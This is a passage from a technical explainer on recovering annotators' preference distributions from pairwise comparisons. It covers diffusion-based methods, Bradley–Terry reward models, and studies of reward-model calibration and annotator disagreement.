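1. Train a diffusion model, which learns the slope of a log-density by removing noise from data, on pairs of winners and losers. Half of the time, replace the loser with noise, so that the network also learns the distribution of winners alone. The losers help because they show where winners are rare.
2. Train a second network on the same comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. It estimates the ratio p*(x′) / p*(x) for any two points.
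3. Draw points from the learned distribution of winners and weight them to imitate a uniform sample. Use them and the estimated ratios to calculate both averages in the formula for τ(x).
4. Start from random points and move them repeatedly along τ(x) times the learned slope, adding less and less noise. The final positions are the samples.

The network in step 2 is an ordinary reward model, and by Theorem 1 its ideal output is already log p* up to a constant. The diffusion model adds a way to sample and a second source of information about the shape of p*. In their main experiments, Mikkola and colleagues compared the full method with their earlier one but not with sampling directly from the exponentiated reward, so it is unclear how much the diffusion model improves on the reward model alone.

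The correction in step 4 is exact only when no noise remains. The difficulty of determining the overall scale of the reward model's scores also affects the estimated field.

### Accuracy with 1,000 comparisons per dimension

The earlier method fits a normalizing flow directly to the verdicts. With little data, flows tend either to concentrate their probability on a few points or to place it far from all of them. To prevent this, the method adds a term that favors high density at the winners, as if they were samples from p*. This is nearly true when each winner is the best of many options, but not when it is the better of two. The term also grows with the number of comparisons, so more data cannot outweigh it. Mikkola and colleagues warned in the earlier paper that the estimates could become too wide with few options per question and many questions.

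The table shows results for simulated experts who followed the Bradley–Terry model with the noise scale that the newer method assumes. The error is again the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The constant-power column uses the newer method with a single value of τ.

| Target | Dimensions | Comparisons | Flow | Constant power | Tempering field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
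| One crescent | 2 | 2,000 | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Ring | 2 | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| One Gaussian | 4 | 4,000 | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Mixture of four Gaussians | 4 | 4,000 | 3.75 | 1.23 | 1.09 |
| Two crossed Gaussians | 6 | 6,000 | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Mixture of four Gaussians | 10 | 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| One Gaussian | 16 | 16,000 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The newer method had the lower error on every target, but a constant power achieved most of the gain without a varying field. In ten dimensions, letting the field vary made the result worse. On a separate measure of error in single coordinates, the newer method scored 0.26 in ten dimensions, compared with 0.19 for the flow. Mikkola and colleagues explain that the method sometimes overestimates the field, which makes the estimated distribution too narrow.

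The flow was also at a disadvantage because its designers developed it mainly for rankings of five options. In the earlier paper, its error on a crescent-shaped target was 0.70 with only 100 pairwise comparisons, half its error here with 2,000. With 100 rankings of five, the error was 0.17. The simulated experts and the sampling of options differed between the papers, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that asking for rankings instead of pairwise comparisons can greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

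In sixteen dimensions, neither method did well by this measure. The target's points lie about five units from their centre, so an error of 5.00 is no better than the error from putting all the probability at the centre. Calculating the error from a finite sample exaggerates it in high dimensions, and the estimate matched the target much better when each coordinate was compared separately. Even so, the result gives little evidence that 16,000 comparisons recovered the joint distribution. Drawing 40,000 samples took about 13 hours.

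In the experiments with more than four dimensions, Mikkola and colleagues also used information that a developer would lack, drawing the options from distributions centred on the target, with three times its variance. With uniform sampling, nearly every comparison would have been between two very improbable points. They suggest that future methods should choose comparisons actively, concentrating on regions where p* is high.

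### A language model's beliefs about housing

The test with Claude 3 Haiku used far less data, with 220 comparisons, or about 28 for each of the eight features. Mikkola and colleagues say the method may not be robust below 100 comparisons per dimension without careful tuning. They obtained the 220 comparisons by converting rankings of five houses that they had collected for the earlier paper.

| Feature | Mean in the housing data | Mean from the tempering field | Mean from the flow |
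|---|---|---|---|
| Median income (tens of thousands of dollars) | 3.87 | 5.89 | 5.83 |
| Age of house (years) | 28.6 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| Average rooms | 5.43 | 6.66 | 6.68 |
| Population of the area | 1,425 | 2,998 | 2,948 |
| Average occupants | 3.07 | 4.70 | 3.36 |

The two methods agree closely on most features, but both put mean income about 50% too high and mean population at twice its true value. Claude may have mistaken beliefs about California, but a simpler explanation is that the comparisons carried too little information. Mikkola and colleagues drew each feature uniformly between its 1st and 99th percentiles in the housing data. The middle of that range is roughly 5.8 for income and 2,900 for population, so an estimate based on almost no information would have about the same means as these two. Some of the distributions are similar in shape, which suggests that the comparisons carried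 some information, but the means are not evidence that they recovered a belief.

### From sixteen dimensions to sentences

Language is a much larger problem. Dumoulin and colleagues used 32,768 comparisons in their experiment with simulated annotators and sentences of up to 50 tokens. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁴ sequences of 50 tokens, and the comparisons could include at most 65,536 of them. At 1,000 comparisons per dimension, 32,768 comparisons would be enough for only about 33 dimensions.

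Few sentences can have appeared in more than one pair, so the comparison graph consisted almost entirely of separate pairs. If each sentence had its own independently fitted score, the data would not have determined the relative probabilities of sentences in separate pairs. Any recovery of the full distribution therefore depended on the network generalising across sentences.

Length makes the problem harder under both rules that Dumoulin and colleagues considered. If each token has a probability of one in ten, two sentences whose lengths differ by 20 tokens differ in probability by a factor of 10²⁰. Under the plain ratio rule, no dataset could measure such a ratio. The length-normalised rule keeps the scores close together, but converting a score back into a log-probability multiplies any error by the sentence's length. An error of 0.1 in the score of a 50-token sentence becomes an error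 of 5 in its log-probability, or a factor of about 150 in its probability.

Even so, the comparisons did change the model's output in the intended way, and developers tune much larger models with datasets that are just as sparse. Dumoulin and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why this works. The first is that natural language occupies a small, structured part of the space of possible sequences (a manifold), and the pretrained model is a particularly good source of pairs from it. Describing a distribution over that part might then take far fewer comparisons than the number of sequences suggests. The second is that the comparisons are far too few to recover p*, but a developer who regularises the training carefully can steer the model in the right direction without the full distribution.

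The Helsinki experiments give some support to the manifold hypothesis, because estimation above four dimensions depended on drawing options from near the target. A pretrained model draws such options for language by generating fluent sentences. It helps less where the annotator's p* assigns high probability to responses that the model rarely generates, because those responses rarely enter the comparison graph.

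Steering could take few comparisons. Suppose p* is the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by e^(θf), where f is one feature, such as politeness, and θ is unknown. If the responses in each pair differ by one unit of f and the choices are nearly even, 400 comparisons are enough to estimate θ with a standard error of 0.1, however many sentences exist. With k independent features, estimating a score difference with the same precision takes a number of comparisons proportional to k, so 32,768 would be enough for about 80 features. The reference model supplies the rest of the distribution, so if p* differs from it in a way the features omit, the estimate will be wrong in that respect, and more comparisons will not correct it.

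The results on sentences fit this account at least as well as they fit full recovery. The published comparison for the tuned model that learned to write both short and long sentences covers only one feature, length. Full recovery would also require the right relative probabilities for sentences of the same length. Dumoulin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

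## What tests of trained reward models show

Suppose 50 annotators compare two replies, A and B, and 30 of them prefer A. The log-odds are log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, so a reward model that has learned the comparison probability scores A 0.405 above B. A model that scores A two points above B also ranks the replies correctly, but it predicts that 88% of annotators prefer A. Its scores make A 7.4 times as probable as B, instead of 1.5 times.

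These two models have the same accuracy because both agree with the same 30 votes, but their cross-entropy losses differ. The loss is 0.673 for the first model and 0.927 for the second, which is worse than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 0.5. The vote share also rules out the second model, since 30 votes would be six standard deviations below the 44 it predicts. However, the 50 votes are only weak evidence of which response annotators prefer, since a fair coin lands heads at least 30 times in 50 about 10% of the time.

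### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually report accuracy on held-out comparisons, which depends only on the order of the scores within each pair. It measures performance only on pairs like those in the test set, and provides little evidence about responses that few training comparisons link to others.

A reward model's accuracy can be low because annotators disagree. If they split 60–40 on every pair, no model can predict more than 60% of individual votes. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report that the majority side contains 63% of annotators on average in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry models on the same dataset, and these agreed with 65% to 66% of individual labels. The two papers handle ties differently,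 so the figures are not strictly comparable, but disagreement among annotators could explain most of the models' shortfall from 100%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether equally good responses get equal scores, as they should. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models are oversensitive to differences between such responses. It uses prompts from RewardBench 2 that can have several acceptable answers, and treats two scores as equivalent if they differ by less than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. Because the measure divides by the spread, it cannot show whether the gap between two scores is the right size in log-odds.

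### How one label per pair inflates the gaps

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair. Suppose a dataset has 50 different pairs, each with a comparison probability of 0.6, instead of 50 labels on one pair. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would treat each label as a target probability of 1. That requires an infinite reward gap, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, so the loss on each pair, −log σ(g) for a gap of g, has no minimum, just as with perfectly consistent labels.

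A model that must treat all 50 pairs alike cannot do this. Widening the gap lowers its loss on the 30 majority verdicts but raises it on the other 20, so its total loss is lowest at a gap of 0.405. Real networks fall between these extremes, so the size of their gaps depends partly on how much they memorise.

On a memorised pair, something other than the annotator has to stop the growth. If the developer adds a penalty of ½λg² for large gaps, the loss is lowest where

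σ(−g) = λg.

The solution is a gap of 2.0 for λ = 0.06 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01. The true comparison probability does not appear in the equation.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows this kind of growth in reward models for graded verdicts. These models have thresholds between the grades, and the scores and thresholds can grow together to make the loss arbitrarily low. The scores of preferred and rejected responses moved apart to extreme values on both training and evaluation data, unless a penalty on the thresholds kept them bounded.

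Stopping early also helps to set the scale. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) considers a model with a free score for each response, all equal at the start. After one step of gradient descent,

r(A) − r(B) = α · [ (wins − losses of A) − (wins − losses of B) ],

where α is the step size. In the opening example, A has ten more wins than losses and B has ten fewer, so the gap is 20α. That is 0.4 if α = 0.02 and 2 if α = 0.1. Another 50 votes with the same split would double it. Further training would correct the gap here, because the votes all concern one pair, but it would not correct the gaps on memorised single labels.

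Developers do run into memorisation. *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere's report on a language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. The team trained its reward model in two stages, with a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then about 350,000 better ones. In the second stage, it used a label of 0.999 for its most reliable comparisons and 0.5 for reliable ties, which correspond to target reward gaps of 6.9 and 0. A label of 0.99 would have made the first target 4.6, so the developers' choice of label partly determines the scale of the rewards.

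*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that long training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's scores but hardly changed the difference between preferred and rejected responses. Raising both scores by the same amount does not change the predicted probabilities.

### Reward gaps on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward gaps shrink when annotators disagree, using individual annotators' labels from two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.

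A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they gave only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotator agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Most of the sampled disputes came from taste or an ambiguous request. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

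They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every individual label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset. The score gaps on disputed pairs resembled those on agreed pairs, even after training on every label. One model, which learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings, had an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie. The gap on disputed pairs was thus only about halfway down to the level for ties, and on the most strongly disputed pairs it was 1.34.

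Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small gaps could identify strong disputes. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random pair from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. The Bradley–Terry models trained on every label scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

The training and test pairs came from the same dataset, so a change of domain cannot explain these results, though it could explain the similar failure of two large public reward models, Skywork (0.494) and Nemotron (0.400). Noise in the categories is harder to rule out. If 80% of all annotators would prefer A, four of them vote the same way 41% of the time, and many such pairs are therefore classed as agreed. This would shrink the measured difference between the categories even for a perfect model.

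A model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.615 and 0.582 on the same test. The datasets therefore contain some information about which pairs divide people, so too little data is not the whole explanation either. But this model was also trained on ties and the strength of preferences, which makes the comparison uneven.

Correct comparison probabilities are also not enough for the detection test. An even split and a unanimous tie both correspond to a score gap of zero, so a model that gives each response a single score cannot distinguish them. The average gaps are therefore better evidence about comparison probabilities than the AUROC is.

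### Calibration and vote shares

A calibration test needs only one label per pair, because it groups pairs with similar predictions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies histogram binning to public preference models because they may be overconfident. Histogram binning sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed share of wins in its bin, here using half of the data. In both datasets the paper plots, the corrected probabilities were closer to the observed rates than the original predictions were.

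A reward model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about every pair. If it predicts 0.6 for two pairs whose true preference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the errors cancel in the average. Repeated votes on each pair would reveal these errors.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, ran such a test with ten votes on each of 1,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes, adopting a random persona for each one. The models tested were autoraters, language models that read both responses and give the probability that one is preferred, without scoring each separately. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

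| Method | Mean squared error against vote share | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the original model | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Training on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Training on 50,000 prompts with one vote each | 0.076 | 87.1% |

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by one number, which the experimenters fit on separate data. This left the verdicts unchanged but reduced the error by 28%, so a good part of the error came from the scale of the log-odds, as in the opening example. With a scalar reward model, the same correction would raise the recovered distribution to a power. Histogram binning has no equally simple effect on the distribution, because the corrected log-odds may no longer add along a chain of responses.

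Vote noise cannot account for the remaining error. With ten votes, it contributes p(1 − p)/10, which is at most 0.025.

The last row shows that single labels need not lead to overconfidence. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0 according to the vote. On average, this reward is highest when p equals the true probability. Both training sets contained 50,000 votes, but the training methods also differed, so the result does not prove that spreading votes over more prompts caused the improvement. The population was also simulated.

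The closest evidence for ordinary reward models comes from Fang, Han and colleagues' *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). They trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama 3.2 3B on either vote shares or majority labels. In the opening example, the target would be 0.6 with vote shares and 1 with majority labels. Training on vote shares produced smaller gaps.

The tests used RewardBench, a standard benchmark of reward model accuracy, and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, so lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

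| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

On PPE-P, all four models ordered at least 57% of pairs correctly, which is better than chance. But the probabilities from three of them had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.5.

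The expected Brier score is the squared error against the true comparison probability p, plus a label-noise term p(1 − p) that is the same for every model and never exceeds 0.25. A score above 0.25 therefore suggests that the model's probabilities are wrong, not just that the labels are noisy. The cause could be a change of domain, since the models were trained on one set of annotators and responses and tested on another. That change is the same for models trained on vote shares and models trained on majority labels from the same data, and the vote-share models did better in both comparisons.

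On RewardBench, by contrast, majority labels did better for MultiPref. RewardBench labels mark one response as correct and do not record how people split. Larger reward gaps improve the Brier score on such pairs whenever the order is right, so a good score there does not show that a model matches vote shares.

Halpern and colleagues tested how well a small collection of reward models can match vote shares when each model counts toward the response it scores higher. On held-out prompts from four datasets, collections of two to four models fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B had a lower squared error than any single model that assigns the whole vote to one response.

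That benchmark is weak because predicting the majority with certainty on a 60–40 split gives an error of 0.16, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 0.405 gives none. The experiment shows that a small group can represent disagreement, but not that a single reward cannot match the vote shares. With few annotators, even perfect predictions have some measured error, which averages 0.06 for four votes on a 60–40 pair. As with the coffee drinkers, matching the vote shares perfectly would not reveal any individual annotator's distribution.

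### Models that output a distribution of rewards

Several newer reward models, such as those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, give each response a distribution of scores. This distribution describes uncertainty or disagreement about a single response, whereas p* divides probability among responses.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such distributions with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its model, trained on 569,000 rated responses, generates scores by removing noise from random numbers. For helpfulness, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline was slightly better on the other two measures of distance.

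The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses whose helpfulness ratings included both low and high values, and for 38% of the responses whose ratings lay within one point of each other. Annotators may in fact disagree about some responses in the second group, because a handful of ratings can miss a real disagreement, so the test cannot show how many of the 38% are false positives.

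This version had learned from ratings, so its success is weak evidence of what a model can learn from comparisons. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on 273,000 comparisons. Since comparisons contain no scores, the researchers gave the preferred and rejected responses artificial targets, which they chose to set one point apart.

Scores can also inflate in reward models that predict ratings on a fixed scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating, then predicts a preference from the chance that a rating drawn for one response exceeds a rating drawn for the other. The paper's gradient analysis shows that training pushes the preferred response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. The scale limits how far scores can grow, but with one label per pair they can still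 cluster at the ends. To counter this, the paper proposes adding labels of good, normal or bad, which confine each response to part of the scale.

Comparisons also don't determine the spread of a score distribution. In the model that Fang and colleagues study, each response's scores are normally distributed, and doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) meet a similar problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, where they let the noise level depend on the annotator's characteristics. To separate rewards from noise levels, they have to assume that part of the formula for the noise level is known.

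Fang and colleagues solve their version of the problem with two extra labels per response, indicating whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. If a response's quality exceeds 0 with probability 0.841 and exceeds 1 with probability 0.5, the mean and standard deviation of its quality must both be 1. In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge.

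With MultiPref as the training data, adding labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 80.4%. On the human preferences in PPE-P, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, and the Brier score improved from 0.242 to 0.239. The plain Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares did slightly better on both PPE-P measures. The added labels contain both the judge's opinion of each response and information about scale, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The much larger gain on RewardBench than on PPE-P suggests that much of the improvement came from the judge's opinion.

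### Annotators with known probabilities

None of these tests measures recovery of p*, because nobody knows a real annotator's p*. Experimenters could instead use a language model as the annotator, since they can calculate its log-probability for each response. They would use the ratio rule to generate verdicts from these probabilities, train a separate reward model on the verdicts, and plot the trained scores against the log-probabilities for each prompt. If Theorem 1 holds, the points for each prompt should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. A slope of 2 would mean that the gaps between scores are twice as large as they should be, and scatter around the line would mean that the scores contain errors that rescaling could not fix.

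This design would rule out a wrong choice rule, a mixture of annotators and careless labelling as causes of failure, so any failure would have to come from the amount of data, the network or the training. It would not test how people choose, which requires experiments with people.

A search found no such test with a current language model. The closest experiment, by Dumoulin and colleagues, used small language models as annotators but did not check a trained reward against the annotators' log-probabilities.

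*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies a related question in language models that predict events in a physics simulator, so the probabilities are of physical events rather than an annotator's preferences. The paper extends the Borda theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues from the order of the fitted scores to their values.

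A small example shows how such a distortion can arise. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The annotator sees which outcome occurred, prefers it in any comparison that includes it, and otherwise tosses a coin. The first outcome then beats the second with probability 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all three pairs and converting them to probabilities gives about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which is flatter than the true distribution. If the developer discards the coin tosses, the first outcome beats the second with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), as the ratio rule requires, and the scores recover the correct distribution.
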